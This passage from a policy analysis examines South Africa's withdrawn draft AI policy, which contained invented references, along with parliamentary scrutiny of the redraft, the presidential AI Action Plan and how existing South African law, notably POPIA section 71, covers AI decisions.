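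Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has set firmer terms for an expert panel on children's lives online. DSIT's *Terms of reference for the Growing Up in the Online World* commit the department to publishing members' declarations of conflicts of interest and to responding to the panel's advice, including advice it cannot adopt. Members must still keep their work confidential, but the duty to respond makes it harder for a department to ignore its experts quietly. DCDT could accept the same duty without delaying the redraft by publishing the panel's final opinion and a short reply alongside it. Otherwise, people commenting in 2027 will be unable to tell whether the panel still had concerns about the new text.

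## The critics' case on accountability and openness

The April draft still contained invented references after officials had reviewed it, five clusters of departments had agreed to it and Cabinet had approved its release. Malatsi told MPs that internal checks had flagged nothing before News24's report, according to TechCentral. Outsiders found the problem within 14 days of publication. DCDT is now sending the replacement through the same closed process, and the main addition is a panel of seven experts whom the minister chose and who advise him in private. Critics can argue that the department is repeating the kind of review that failed, this time over almost a year.

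### What MPs asked in May

On 28 April, two days after Malatsi announced the withdrawal, the African National Congress (ANC) MPs who follow communications policy demanded an explanation. In a statement, they questioned the diligence of the minister's office and called on him to appear before the portfolio committee. They also wanted the full scope of the internal review, ITWeb reported. The ANC is the largest party in the governing coalition. Malatsi belongs to the Democratic Alliance, the ANC's coalition partner and rival, so party interest may have sharpened the criticism. ANC ministers sat in the Cabinet that approved the draft.

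In *Malatsi asks to appear before Parliament*, Mzekandaba (2026) reported that Malatsi wrote to the committee on the same day, asking to appear and explain once the internal investigation was complete. But the committee called DCDT to an online meeting on 26 May, while the investigation was still open. In its notice, the Parliament of South Africa (2026) said the committee wanted the department to account for the implications of the withdrawal, the plan for a "credible and consultative" policy, and the consequences for those responsible.

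MPs complained that the department's presentation was too brief and covered the remedies but not what had happened, according to ITWeb. Jordan-Dyani, the director-general, replied that DCDT was limiting what it disclosed because public service rules and labour law governed the disciplinary process and the officials under investigation were entitled to fair treatment. She promised the committee an update when the process ended, Moonstone reported.

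Her reason justifies withholding names and evidence, but it does not explain why the department could not list each approval stage, the office responsible for it and what that office had checked. Such a list would have answered the committee's main question without prejudging anyone's case.

MPs learned more from their questions than from the presentation. Shaik Imraan Subrathie, an ANC MP, asked whether the drafters had used AI at any stage and whether a human had overseen it. Malatsi answered only that nothing had raised a red flag at the time, but Jordan-Dyani disclosed the use of ChatGPT. Adil Nchabeleng, of the opposition uMkhonto weSizwe party, saw nothing wrong in principle with using AI and asked what the department's guidelines were. Malatsi conceded that DCDT had lacked the internal guardrails to catch undeclared use, and he acknowledged a "massive oversight".

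### The two suspended officials

Several MPs feared that DCDT would make scapegoats of the two officials it had suspended. Many people had handled the draft, and committee members repeatedly asked whether two people's conduct could explain a failure on that scale. Jordan-Dyani said the department did not want "a punitive process" and was trying to instil accountability. Malatsi accepted that the failure went beyond individuals.

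These answers make it harder for the department to put all the blame on the two suspended officials later. But the department has announced no other suspensions, and it appointed both the investigating officer and the chairs of the disciplinary hearings. Such an inquiry is better suited to deciding whether a drafter broke the rules than to judging the director-general or the minister, who both handled the document before it was published.

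The suspensions may still be fair if the two officials used ChatGPT without disclosing it and did not check its references, whatever their superiors did. The scapegoat concern is about whether anyone more senior will also be held accountable. Malatsi has admitted that he and his staff did not verify the references, but an admission before a committee carries no penalty. The committee would need the investigation's findings to take the matter further, and the department had expected to finish the process by late July.

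### How Malatsi chose the panel

MPs also asked about the panel's cost, composition and selection criteria. Malatsi described its unpaid members as "globally recognised" and said he had looked for a balance of academia, governance, technology and cybersecurity in a team of manageable size. That answer does not cover how he found the members or whether anyone else could have applied. Malisa-van der Walt, a researcher at Stellenbosch University's Centre for Information Integrity in Africa, wrote in an August Daily Maverick article on credibility that Malatsi had "hand-picked" the seven.

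Ministers often choose their own advisers, and an open call for nominations takes time. The appointments took effect five days after the withdrawal, when Malatsi was trying to avoid a long gap without a policy. The need for speed was a reasonable defence for not holding an open call in May, but it is weaker now that the redraft is running four months behind the May plan. Open nominations would have taken a few weeks, a small part of that delay, and would have spared the panel this criticism.

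The panel's membership is also narrow. Three of the seven members are university researchers, two are lawyers, and two work for state bodies, so the panel is independent of DCDT but not entirely independent of government. None comes from a trade union, a consumer organisation or a company that develops AI. The lack of a union representative is the most serious gap, because Rosman, the panel's chair, expects AI to destroy a great many jobs.

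Other critics accept the panel but worry about what it will overlook. In *The new national AI policy panel must consider higher education internationalisation*, Ndzendze (2026), a professor of politics at the University of Johannesburg, welcomed the appointments and raised a subject that the April draft had missed. He asked how universities with different approaches to AI could run joint degrees, and how confidently they could exchange students. He also asked how the South African Qualifications Authority, which validates foreign degrees, should treat a qualification that a student may have earned with AI's help. The draft had proposed an AI skills strategy covering universities, but according to Ndzendze it did not name the Department of Higher Education and Training among the bodies that would implement the policy.

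Adding an eighth member would not solve this problem, since three panellists already work at universities and many other fields could make a similar case. The problem is a stronger argument for the colloquium that MPs wanted, a larger meeting where many groups could raise omissions before DCDT rewrote the text. The format was familiar, as *South Africa's draft AI policy headed to cabinet* (Musgrave, 2026) mentioned a recent colloquium on developing and implementing the AI policy framework. Malatsi replied that the department would still engage with outside groups and that the panel would guide those discussions.

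A colloquium would have been a poor substitute for the panel. People at a large meeting can point out a missing subject, but they are unlikely to work through 86 pages and test the evidence for each proposal. The earlier colloquium evidently did not expose the false references. But the two methods serve different purposes, and DCDT had time for both. ASSAf, the national science academy, welcomed the work of expert bodies and, in the same statement, called for greater transparency.

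### The meeting in November

By November the committee wanted to know about the new draft. TechCentral reported on the 24th that the officials rewriting the policy had told MPs they had no mandate to brief them. Whitehead (2026) gave the same account later that day in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*. It is unclear whether the committee took any formal step to obtain the briefing. The committee also considered a proposal for a dedicated AI Act.

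Officials who say they have no mandate usually mean that someone more senior has not authorised them to speak, in this case probably Malatsi or Jordan-Dyani. Malatsi seems not to have been at the meeting, since he could have given permission or answered the questions himself. He may have refused permission beforehand, or nobody may have asked him. A refusal would be a deliberate decision to keep MPs uninformed, which is much more serious than poor preparation.

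Neither explanation binds the committee. South Africa's Constitution allows any committee of the National Assembly to summon people to give evidence and to demand documents or reports, and it requires ministers to give Parliament full and regular reports on matters under their control. MPs can therefore call Malatsi or put written questions to him. He answered one on this subject before the first draft was published. Legalbrief's *SA drafts policy to regulate AI use* (2026) quotes him as telling Parliament that he could not give a definitive date for a "comprehensive AI Safety and Equity Bill".

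The refusal is awkward for the department because Malatsi, the minister, discussed the redraft at a conference in September, and Rosman, an unpaid adviser, talked about it publicly in late November and early December. The comparison is not exact, since Rosman can give his own opinions, whereas an official speaks for the minister. Even so, someone who followed the technology press in those weeks may have learned more about the policy than an MP who attended the committee.

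The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), a worldwide association of parliaments, invited South Africa's parliament to a webinar as one of two with "active but very different" programmes for overseeing AI. The IPU said the portfolio committee was scrutinising the development of the national policy. The committee can do little scrutiny if the people writing the policy will not discuss it.

### How far Cabinet confidentiality extends

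South African departments normally keep a draft policy unpublished until Cabinet approves it for comment, as DCDT did with the April draft. Cabinet's members share responsibility for its decisions, so they need to be able to disagree in private and then defend the result together. If a department published its draft first, the public could mistake one minister's proposal for government policy, and lobbyists could start campaigning against clauses that Cabinet might have removed anyway.

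The law supports much of this secrecy. The Promotion of Access to Information Act of 2000, which gives people a right to see government records, does not apply to the records of Cabinet and its committees. The Act also lets officials refuse access to a department's working drafts and the advice it receives, but does not oblige them to. DCDT therefore has a sound basis for withholding the redraft, but more choice over what it says about the work.

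The department used that freedom in February 2026, about a month before Cabinet considered the first draft. Acts Online's *Draft National Policy on Artificial Intelligence Progresses to Economic Cluster* (2026) records that officials took the committee through the remaining steps. They also discussed the policy's content, and Alfred Mmoto, a deputy director-general, told MPs that it would promote language models for languages with relatively few speakers. Fasken (2026) noted that DCDT had submitted a presentation to the committee. Baker McKenzie could already tell its clients that the policy had five pillars and would rely on several existing regulators instead of a single new one. MPs and lawyers knew the main design before Cabinet approved anything, although the text stayed confidential.

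The department's silence in November is easier to defend than it would have been in February, when it had a complete draft that the clusters had accepted. In November its officials were probably still writing, and they might have dropped a proposal a week after describing it to MPs. If the department follows its own precedent, it will brief the committee around February 2027, shortly before Cabinet considers the redraft, and silence then would be much harder to defend.

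In November, officials could have said whether they would meet the 30 November deadline and why the Cabinet date had moved to March. They could also have named the bodies on the drafting team and the groups they had consulted, and reported the outcome of the disciplinary process. They could have done all this without describing any proposal, because none of it depends on the policy's wording or on a decision Cabinet has yet to make.

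DCDT could also publish the redraft's list of references before Cabinet meets. The list would hint at the policy's direction, so the department would lose a little confidentiality. But librarians, journal editors and journalists could check every entry within days, and the department could correct any mistakes before ministers endorse the text. This kind of outside check exposed the problems in the first draft.

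### Whether later public comment is enough

The department's best answer to its critics is that, although the drafting was private, everyone will be able to read the full redraft and respond to it before Cabinet decides whether to adopt it. Public comment can also change a policy substantially if officials are willing to revise it.

But public comment at that stage is better suited to correcting a draft than to changing its basic design. Once ministers have approved a text for release, the department has a reason to defend it, and readers cannot see the options that the drafters rejected. For example, the plan to let individual sectors write their own AI strategies is a large change from the April draft, but the public can formally comment on it only after DCDT has built the new policy around it.

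DCDT worked more openly in 2024, when it published a framework and invited responses before writing a full policy. It could have repeated that step on a smaller scale by releasing the framing document it gave to the expert panel. A short consultation on that document would have let people argue about the policy's direction while it was still easy to change.

Early openness would also have helped with public trust, which the outside critics treat as the main problem. Rendani Mbuvha, an AI researcher at Wits University, told The Citizen that the affair showed an urgent need to train policymakers in the technology's promise and shortcomings. By the end of May, TechCentral had run an article headlined "South Africa is sleepwalking into another AI policy failure". Khusela Sangoni, the committee's chair, included public trust in the title of her July speech to an industry symposium. She argued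 there that governance is a strategic advantage and not a brake on innovation (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Parly chairperson touts ‘adaptive’ regulatory regime*). People who doubt the department's competence have little reason to be reassured by work they cannot see, even if it is good.

Some critics are more concerned about the time already lost. ITWeb described South Africa as "somewhat on the back foot" while Nigeria, Mauritius and Rwanda were developing their own AI strategies and policies. Nokuthula Olorunju, whose doctoral thesis at the University of Cape Town examines AI regulation, criticised the country's long-standing "wait-and-see" approach in ITWeb's *UCT research warns SA cannot delay AI regulation* (2026). The record supports these critics, since work on the policy began in 2020 and took more than five years to produce a draft for comment. The withdrawal therefore accounts for only about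 a year of the total delay.

The demands for speed and for wider consultation can conflict, since every extra round of comment takes weeks. But the measures the committee asked for take much less time. A briefing for MPs takes a morning, and DCDT could have held a one-day colloquium in June or July while the panel was reviewing the old draft.

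## The case for acting before the policy is finished

In November 2026, while the redraft was still under way, President Cyril Ramaphosa took a large delegation to Silicon Valley and ordered a separate AI Action Plan. The plan is due in February 2027, about a month before the new policy is due to go to Cabinet. The argument for this approach is that South Africa can attract investment, train people and use AI in clinics and schools while the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies finishes the policy.

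### The visit and the order for a plan

Ramaphosa landed in California on 14 November, according to the South African Government's *President Cyril Ramaphosa arrives in Silicon Valley* (2026), for a programme that ran until the 21st. About 300 people went with him, including about 30 students, and members of the group visited Google, Cisco and Microsoft. The group included nine Cabinet ministers, according to Nzimande's *A luxurious Silicon Valley trip cannot fix what the South African government had broken at home* (2026).

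Patel (2026) reported in *After AI policy setback, Malatsi takes SA's AI ambitions to Silicon Valley* that Malatsi was one of the nine. Rosman also travelled. The minister and the adviser most closely involved in the redraft were therefore present while Ramaphosa was planning something separate from it.

Ramaphosa described the plan in his weekly newsletter on 23 November, but he had ordered it earlier. On 16 November, Patel (2026) reported a 90-day deadline in *'We must act fast'*, and Ramaphosa repeated it in his closing address on 20 November. The South African Government's *Statement on the Cabinet meeting of Wednesday, 25 November 2026* (2026), issued on 27 November, counts the 90 days from the delegation's return. That was the weekend of 21 and 22 November, so the plan is due around 20 February 2027. Ramaphosa intends to outline it in his State of the Nation Address that month, but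 the address usually falls in the first half of February, so he may have to speak before the plan is complete.

Cabinet wants the plan to assign responsibilities to institutions, set out how to fund start-ups, and propose investment partnerships for infrastructure and public services. The funding should follow a "failing-forward approach", which presumably means that the state accepts some failures and learns from them. *President gives govt 90 days to develop AI action plan* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Ramaphosa's instructions were broader and named four priorities: better public services, investment in AI infrastructure, home-grown AI capability, and preparation for risks such as cyberattacks and disruption at work.

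A small team led by the Presidency, with members from government departments, state agencies, business and universities, will write the plan. The plan will draw on ten points proposed by Andile Ngcaba, chair of the investment firm Convergence Partners. ITWeb reported that Ngcaba has also put up R25 million towards a proposed R100 million venture capital fund for technology start-ups. The government would match what entrepreneurs commit and add a credit guarantee, which covers part of a lender's loss when a borrower cannot repay.

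Neither the Cabinet statement's item on AI nor the newsletter, as reported in SAnews' *Government to develop AI action plan* (2026), mentions the delayed policy. Ramaphosa did write that the country needed safeguards, independent evaluation, and laws and regulations that protect privacy and human rights while encouraging innovation. DCDT's policy is meant to prepare much of this, so he and those who would wait disagree mainly about the order of work.

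### How an action plan differs from a national policy

A national policy sets out intentions, whereas an action plan picks projects and gives each one a budget, a deadline and a responsible office.

| | AI Action Plan | National AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A team led by the Presidency | DCDT, with advice from the expert panel |
| Next date | Due around 20 February 2027 | Before Cabinet in March 2027 |
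| Public comment | None announced | 60 days, once Cabinet approves publication |
| Effect on companies | None directly, but it can lead to contracts | None directly, but it can lead to laws |

Governments do not usually hold a 60-day consultation before they buy software or train teachers, so the lack of a comment period is not improper in itself. But the plan still has outside contributors. Ramaphosa said it would use ideas from the visit and from local business leaders, researchers and entrepreneurs. Cabinet's description of the delegation lists academics, students, research institutions, business and the public sector, but not trade unions. An investor such as Ngcaba can offer both money and a ten-point plan, while a union worried about layoffs has no comparable way to contribute unless the Presidency invites it.

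### Where the two could conflict

The most likely conflict is over departments' powers. The action plan must clarify "institutional responsibilities" by February, and the redraft must do the same in March. The April draft addressed this with seven new institutions. If the Presidency gives a task to one body and DCDT's policy gives it to another, Cabinet will have to reverse a decision only weeks old or change the redraft before releasing it.

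Ntshavheni, the Minister in the Presidency, added to the uncertainty on 18 November. SAnews' *Government will align existing AI initiatives for tangible outcomes* (2026) reports that she said the visit would inform a committee of ministers that already runs a digital transformation roadmap, and asked, "How do we rejig that roadmap?" She also said officials were still discussing whether the country needed guidelines or a policy framework. By then, DCDT had spent more than six months replacing a draft policy whose release she had announced. Perhaps she meant only the form of the rules. She said guidelines would not make compliance optional, but for private companies that would be true only if an Act backed them.

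Data centres could cause a different kind of conflict. Ramaphosa wants South Africa to export computing services, using its renewable energy capacity to attract investors. A company building a large data centre will want firm terms on electricity, water and land, and on which country's rules govern its customers' data. If the national policy later favoured stricter conditions, such as keeping certain public records inside the country or reserving computing time for local researchers, the government would have to exempt the early investors or break its commitments to them.

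The risk in procurement is easier to overlook. Suppose a department signs a five-year contract in March 2027 for software that screens applications for social grants, and the policy, finished later that year, calls for officials to explain automated decisions to the people affected. If the contract does not require the supplier to provide those explanations, the department must pay for a change or go without them. South Africa's Constitution requires the state to buy fairly, transparently and competitively, which helps a department choose a supplier honestly but does not specify what the software should be able to explain.

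### What waiting may cost

Ramaphosa told reporters that South Africa could not stay on the sidelines and might fall further behind other countries if it failed to embrace AI, according to SAnews' *AI can help tackle South Africa’s service delivery challenges* (2026). His prediction is plausible because skills take years to build, and delaying an engineer's training from 2027 to 2029 would also delay when that engineer could contribute. It is less clear how much of the lag would be caused by not having a policy.

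The most alarming forecast is Rosman's, reported by van Rooyen, that AI will eliminate "ridiculous numbers of jobs", a loss the policy cannot yet fully address. Rosman knows what the systems can do, so the warning deserves attention, but "ridiculous numbers" is too vague to check against later employment figures. The country is already exposed to job losses, since Statistics South Africa put official unemployment above 30% throughout 2025, though that figure does not measure how much of the unemployment AI caused.

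The forecast is also a weaker reason for haste than it first appears. Job losses are a reason to act sooner only if acting sooner would reduce them. Some would happen whatever the government did, since a foreign company can replace a South African call centre with software without government approval. Retraining would help those workers, and there is little reason to delay it until Cabinet adopts a policy. But promoting AI use within South Africa could also make job losses happen sooner. Naidoo (2026), in *South Africa’s AI strategy must be pro-employment*, argued that the country should steer adoption towards tools that assist workers instead of letting AI displace them. Rosman's forecast therefore supports starting early on the workforce part of the action plan much more than starting early on the whole plan.

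Evidence on adoption is thin. Ramaphosa wrote that use of AI by South African businesses and individuals "continues to grow", but SAnews' report of the newsletter gives no figure. If he is right, AI use has grown without a policy, which suggests that private users are not waiting for one. Some staff also use AI tools without their company's control. *South Africa is the land of AI contradiction* (Schutters, 2026) described this "shadow AI" as a threat to data protection, a problem that more adoption would not solve.

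The record on computing power is more concrete. Training and running large AI models takes data centres full of specialised chips, and a country without them must rent capacity abroad. SAnews' *President explores deeper AI, technology partnerships with Silicon Valley giants* (2026) reports that Microsoft's local chief executive told Ramaphosa the data centre it opened in 2019 was the first in South Africa by one of the giant cloud companies. In March 2025 Microsoft said it would spend a further R5.4 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure in the country by the end of 2027. Cassava Technologies, an African data-centre and network company, announced the same month that it would install Nvidia's AI chips at its South African sites.

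The two announcements of 2025 are commitments that companies can delay or cut, whereas the 2019 opening has already happened. All three came before the government had published a draft policy. The new venture fund's R100 million is less than 2% of what Microsoft said it would spend. The fund could help a few dozen small companies, but it would not buy much computing power.

### Whether the missing policy has held anything up

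The newsletter, the Cabinet statement and ITWeb's account of the plan name no investment or programme that has stalled for lack of a policy. Ntshavheni's examples suggest that AI projects can go ahead without one. She said that South Africa was not starting from scratch, and cited AI-enabled surgery and an AI institute that the government launched in 2022 with two universities. Both went ahead years before the policy had a first draft.

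This does not prove that delay is harmless. A company that chooses Kenya or Morocco because South Africa's rules are unclear has no reason to announce it, so lost investment is much harder to see than investment that arrives. DLA Piper has warned its clients about a longer and more uncertain path, which shows that lawyers treat the gap as a business risk. But a government arguing for urgency has good reason to name a stalled project if it knows of one, and its failure to name any is some evidence that it knows of none.

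Other obstacles may matter more. Oosthuizen (2026), in *An open letter to the President*, praised Ramaphosa's ambition but argued that clean audits, working wastewater systems and digital identity had to come first. The argument is strong for many public services. Software that predicts which water pipes will burst is of little use to a municipality that cannot pay for repairs, and a municipality with unreliable accounts cannot use them to make reliable forecasts. The argument is weaker for other services. A hospital, for example, can use AI to help read X-rays even if the town's sewage works are broken. Still, the problems Oosthuizen lists would slow the action plan even if Cabinet adopted a perfect AI policy now.

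Because of the delay, DCDT no longer has a date for the regulations and guidelines, and the ombudsperson and insurance fund proposed in the April draft cannot start operating. On the evidence so far, the lack of a policy harms investors less than it harms people who might need protection or compensation that existing law does not give them.

### Choices made before the public can comment

The main reply to Ramaphosa also rests on that cost. If the state deploys AI before agreeing any rules, it may settle the questions the public was supposed to be consulted on. The action plan is due around 20 February, and comments on the redraft would probably close between early May and mid-June. Officials could therefore spend roughly three months signing agreements under the plan before the public finishes commenting.

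Some of those decisions would be hard to undo. Once a department has moved its records to one company's systems and trained its staff on them, switching is expensive, even if hundreds of people then write in to say the records should have stayed under public control. A new office with a budget and employees is also hard to close. By June, officials reading the comments would have a strong reason to prefer a policy that fits what they had already bought.

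The reply is a much weaker argument against training and small trials. Nobody's rights depend on whether a teacher takes an AI course before or after Cabinet adopts a policy. A three-month trial in a single clinic can end if it goes badly, and its results would give people something better to comment on than an abstract proposal. Several delegates wanted such practical work. The entrepreneur Siyabulela Xuza welcomed Ramaphosa's call for practical projects and said that start-ups and small businesses needed support, according to SAnews' *Silicon Valley visit inspires SA students, entrepreneurs to drive AI innovation* (2026).

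The state would do better to start with whatever it can easily reverse, and to postpone long contracts, large data-centre deals and any system that decides who receives a grant or a permit. A department that cannot wait could sign for one year instead of five and require the supplier to meet the national policy once Cabinet adopts it. Suppliers would charge for that uncertainty, but probably less than for rebuilding a finished system.

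The Presidency could also publish a draft of the action plan in January and take comments for two weeks. That would be a poor substitute for a 60-day comment period on the policy, but it would fit inside the 90-day deadline and let people outside the delegation object before the money is committed.

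## What existing law covers in the meantime

In September Pansy Tlakula, chair of the Information Regulator, South Africa's data protection authority, went further than Malatsi's warning of a "policy vacuum". She said that without a national AI policy "it's a free for all" (Mzekandaba, 2026, *InfoReg unpacks regulatory complexities posed by AI*).

A national policy does not bind companies, so its absence has removed no legal duty. Banks, employers and software firms must still follow the same Acts as before the withdrawal, and Tlakula's office can fine them under one of them. Her remark is fairer as a description of how organisations behave than of the law, since she added that they write their own internal AI policies, if they have any. DLA Piper was more exact when it told clients that South Africa has no "specific" AI policy or regulation.

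Commentators also disagree about whether South Africa needs new law. In *Regulating AI*, published in TechCentral, de Vos (2026) argued that it does not, and that it lacks the evidence to apply existing laws when AI-enabled actions go wrong. The legal scholar Olorunju (2026), in *Why South Africa needs a constitutional approach to AI regulation*, replied in effect that waiting has left gaps that expose citizens to bias, deepfakes and data theft. South Africa already has statutes on all three harms, so citizens' protection depends largely on whether an injured person can use them.

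### Section 71 of POPIA

The Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 (POPIA) controls how public and private bodies handle information about people. Parliament passed it long before ChatGPT existed, but section 71 is the nearest thing South Africa has to a general rule on AI decisions. The section applies when four conditions are met:

1. The decision has legal consequences for a person, or affects that person substantially.
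2. It rests "solely" on automated processing.
3. The processing uses personal information.
4. The purpose is to build a profile of the person, such as their creditworthiness, health, reliability or performance at work.

A system that rejects job applicants by scoring their CVs would meet all four conditions if no human took part. A system that looks for cracks in photographs of water pipes would not, because it does not profile anyone.

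If the section applies, the organisation may not make the decision that way unless it fits one of two exceptions. The first covers decisions connected with making or carrying out a contract, provided the organisation has either met the person's request or taken "appropriate measures" to protect the person's interests. The second covers decisions governed by a law or an industry code of conduct that specifies protective measures.

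For contracts, the Act defines the appropriate measures. The person must have an opportunity to make representations about the decision, and must receive enough information about the "underlying logic" of the processing to do so. iAfrica listed explicit consent among the exceptions and human review among the safeguards, but section 71 mentions neither. A consent box ticked on an application form therefore does not exempt a company from the section, although consent is a defence if the person later sues for damages.

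The weakest part of the section is the word "solely". Novazi (2025), in *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA*, warned that a company could avoid the section by having an employee rubber-stamp the system's recommendations. European guidance on a similar rule requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the outcome. The European Union's highest court went further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. South African courts may consider foreign law but need not follow it, so a local company cannot be sure how much human involvement is enough.

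Lawyers also disagree about whether section 71 prohibits such decisions or only lets people object to them. The wording, that a person "may not be subject to" the decision, favours a prohibition. In that case, a company must have its safeguards ready before it uses the system. Novazi found no express right to an explanation and recommended adding one. But a general account of how credit scoring works would hardly help a refused applicant make representations, so there is a good argument that the applicant must at least learn which of their own details counted against them.

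### How the Information Regulator enforces it

Anyone may complain to the Regulator in writing, and the Regulator can also investigate on its own initiative. It can try to settle the matter, demand information, summon witnesses and, with a warrant, search premises. It may refer the case to its Enforcement Committee. After considering the committee's recommendation, the Regulator can serve an enforcement notice that orders the organisation to take specified steps or stop the processing. The organisation has 30 days to appeal to the High Court, and an appeal normally suspends the notice.

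Breaking section 71 is not itself an offence, but ignoring an enforcement notice is. The Regulator can impose a fine of up to R10 million, or a court can impose a prison sentence of up to ten years, only once that happens. A company could therefore run an unlawful system for years, correct it when the notice arrives, and pay no fine. People who suffered loss could still sue for damages without having to prove intent or negligence.

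The Regulator's best-known recent penalty is a R1 million fine against First National Bank. *FNB issued with R1m fine for POPIA violation* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reported in October that a fault in the bank's app had exposed the details of 88 home loan applicants to 696 unauthorised people. The fine was possible because nine of the applicants had their account numbers exposed, and POPIA makes serious failures to protect account numbers an offence. It has no equivalent offence for automated decisions.

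Sizwe Snail ka Mtuze, a professor of cyber law, saw the bank's fine as a sign of more active enforcement by the Regulator (Tredger, 2026, *SA’s data legislation advancing but gaps remain as AI is entrenched*). Tlakula was more critical of her own office's results. She said public bodies tend to avoid fines by complying within the time allowed, or else go to court (Mzekandaba, 2026, *POPIA grace period limits regulator’s fines*). The Electoral Commission and Lancet Laboratories each paid R100,000, and a court halved a municipality's R500,000 fine.

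AI also makes violations harder to detect. POPIA limits how long an organisation may keep personal information, but Tshepo Boikanyo, the Regulator's executive for POPIA, said his office does not know what happens to that information inside AI models. The Act lets the Regulator demand an explanation from the company, but the Regulator would still need staff who can tell whether the explanation is true.

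### Equality, consumer, criminal and copyright law

Several older laws apply to AI without mentioning it.

| Law | Provision that matters | Effect on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion of Equality and Prevention of Unfair Discrimination Act, 2000 | Section 13 | Once a complainant makes out a basic case, the respondent must disprove the discrimination or, in most cases, show that it was fair |
| Employment Equity Act, 1998 | Section 8 | Employers may not use psychological tests or similar assessments unless these are valid, reliable and unbiased |
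| Consumer Protection Act, 2008 | Section 61 | Suppliers are liable for physical harm from unsafe or defective goods, without proof of negligence |
| Cybercrimes Act, 2020 | Section 16 | Sharing an intimate image without consent is a crime, whether the image is real or simulated |
| Copyright Act, 1978 | Section 12 | Allows fair dealing for purposes such as research, private study and criticism, with no exception written for AI training |
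| Common law of delict (civil wrongs) | The fault requirement | A claimant must usually prove negligence or intent, as well as causation and loss |

Apartheid sorted neighbourhoods by race, so a system can discriminate racially through home addresses even without data on applicants' race. Under section 13 of the equality Act, a complainant who shows that pattern can make the company justify it, which is especially useful because outsiders cannot inspect the company's model. The pattern is difficult to find, however, because a refused applicant cannot see other applicants' results.

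The Cybercrimes Act partly addresses Olorunju's concern about deepfakes. Section 16 makes it a crime to share a fake sexual image, but it does not cover a fake video of a politician taking a bribe. Prosecutors would need another offence, such as fraud, or the politician would have to sue for defamation.

Liability law is strongest for physical injury. The Consumer Protection Act defines goods to include software, but courts may still have to decide whether a chatbot on a remote server is a good or a service. Section 61 of the Act excludes purely financial loss, so a person who loses savings on a chatbot's advice would usually have to prove negligence. The developer and the company that deployed the system could each blame the other. Copyright owners' South African rights cover copying in South Africa, but most large models are trained elsewhere.

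### What regulators have told companies

Financial regulators have done the most visible work. The Financial Sector Conduct Authority (FSCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers, and the Prudential Authority supervises whether those firms are sound. In November 2025 they released *Artificial Intelligence in the South African Financial Sector* (Hlophe and Mabetha, 2025), a joint study based on a 2024 survey. It reported that just over half of banks already used AI. Firms named data protection law as the most significant regulatory constraint, which suggests that existing law already limits how they use AI.

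The study suggested that disclosing the use of AI in credit assessments "can assist consumers". The regulators' press release, *Financial Sector Conduct Authority and Prudential Authority release report on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was firmer and said institutions "should clearly disclose" it, but neither document created a duty to do so.

The two authorities and the Reserve Bank followed the study with a discussion paper. Mawson (2026) reports in *Financial sector AI sprints ahead of rules* that fewer than three in ten institutions using AI had board-level oversight and processes to validate their models. Nine in ten called data privacy an ethical priority, but only 48% had ethical guidelines. These figures come from the 2024 survey, so practice may have improved since.

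In the paper, the regulators ask whether they should sort AI systems into high, medium and low risk, and who inside an institution should answer for them. They also ask whether firms depend too heavily on a few AI providers (van Rooyen, 2026, *Regulators want answers on use of AI in financial sector*). The FSCA said the paper "does not prescribe regulatory requirements". The African Mirror expected a formal framework no sooner than early 2027, but comments are due towards the end of February 2027, so the framework will probably come later than that. The regulators did not need the national policy to begin. They cited the 2024 framework and their powers under the Financial Sector Regulation Act.

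Some regulators' rules are already binding. *Banks face stricter AI scrutiny as regulator sharpens focus* (Malinga, 2026) reports that the Prudential Authority has introduced standards on cyber security, cloud computing and sending data offshore. Providers of automated financial advice must meet standards on human oversight and algorithm testing, iAfrica reported. The South African Health Products Regulatory Authority regulates health software that counts as a medical device. A general-purpose chatbot fits none of these categories.

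### Officials, lawyers and invented citations

The state seems to have no single set of AI rules for staff in every department. DCDT already has internal rules. *FSCA builds AI guardrails as digital regulation expands* (Malinga, 2026) reported in September that the FSCA is developing an AI framework as part of its own digital programme.

Courts have dealt with invented references without an AI statute, because lawyers already have a duty not to mislead a court. In *Parker v Forsyth* (2023), a magistrate in Johannesburg found that attorneys had relied on fictitious cases from ChatGPT. He thought they had been careless, not dishonest, and that the embarrassment was probably punishment enough.

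Judges have since become stricter. In *Mavundla v MEC* (January 2025), the High Court in Pietermaritzburg could find only two of the nine cases that a law firm had cited. The judge ordered the firm itself to pay the costs of two extra hearings and referred the matter to the Legal Practice Council, which disciplines lawyers. In *Northbound Processing* (June 2025), lawyers used a tool advertised as trained only on South African judgments, but it also produced fictitious cases. The High Court in Johannesburg referred them to the Council as well, though their client won.

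These cases support applying existing law, because the duty was clear and a professional body could impose penalties. The opposing side also had a reason to check the citations, whereas a policy document has no opposing lawyer to catch a false reference.

### A bank refuses a loan automatically

Suppose a nurse applies for a loan on a bank's app and the system refuses it before any employee has seen the application. Section 71 applies because the refusal is based on a profile of the nurse's creditworthiness and has a substantial effect. Since the bank has not met the nurse's request, it needs the safeguards or the exception for laws and codes.

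The nurse can start by asking the bank for its reasons. Section 62 of the National Credit Act of 2005 requires a lender that refuses credit to give the "dominant reason" in writing on request. A short answer such as "insufficient income" might satisfy that section. Under POPIA, the nurse can ask for the logic behind the decision and a chance to respond, perhaps by showing that the system missed income from night shifts.

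If the bank refuses, the nurse can complain to the Information Regulator, which can order the bank to provide the safeguards or stop using the system in that way. The nurse can also sue for damages, but would have to show what loss the refusal caused. The National Financial Ombud Scheme handles complaints against banks free of charge and may be quicker. If the nurse suspects discrimination, an equality court can award compensation and order an audit of the bank's practices.

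None of this entitles the nurse to the loan. The National Credit Act lets a lender refuse credit on reasonable commercial grounds, so the bank can hear the nurse's objection and still refuse. It may also argue that an industry code already protects applicants, or that a clerk approved the refusal. Section 71 does not itself require the bank to tell the nurse that a machine made the decision, so the nurse may never think to rely on that section.

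### A foreign chatbot causes harm

Suppose a company with no South African office offers a chatbot worldwide. The chatbot advises a user in Durban to combine two medicines, and the user ends up in hospital. It also falsely tells several people that a local teacher was convicted of fraud.

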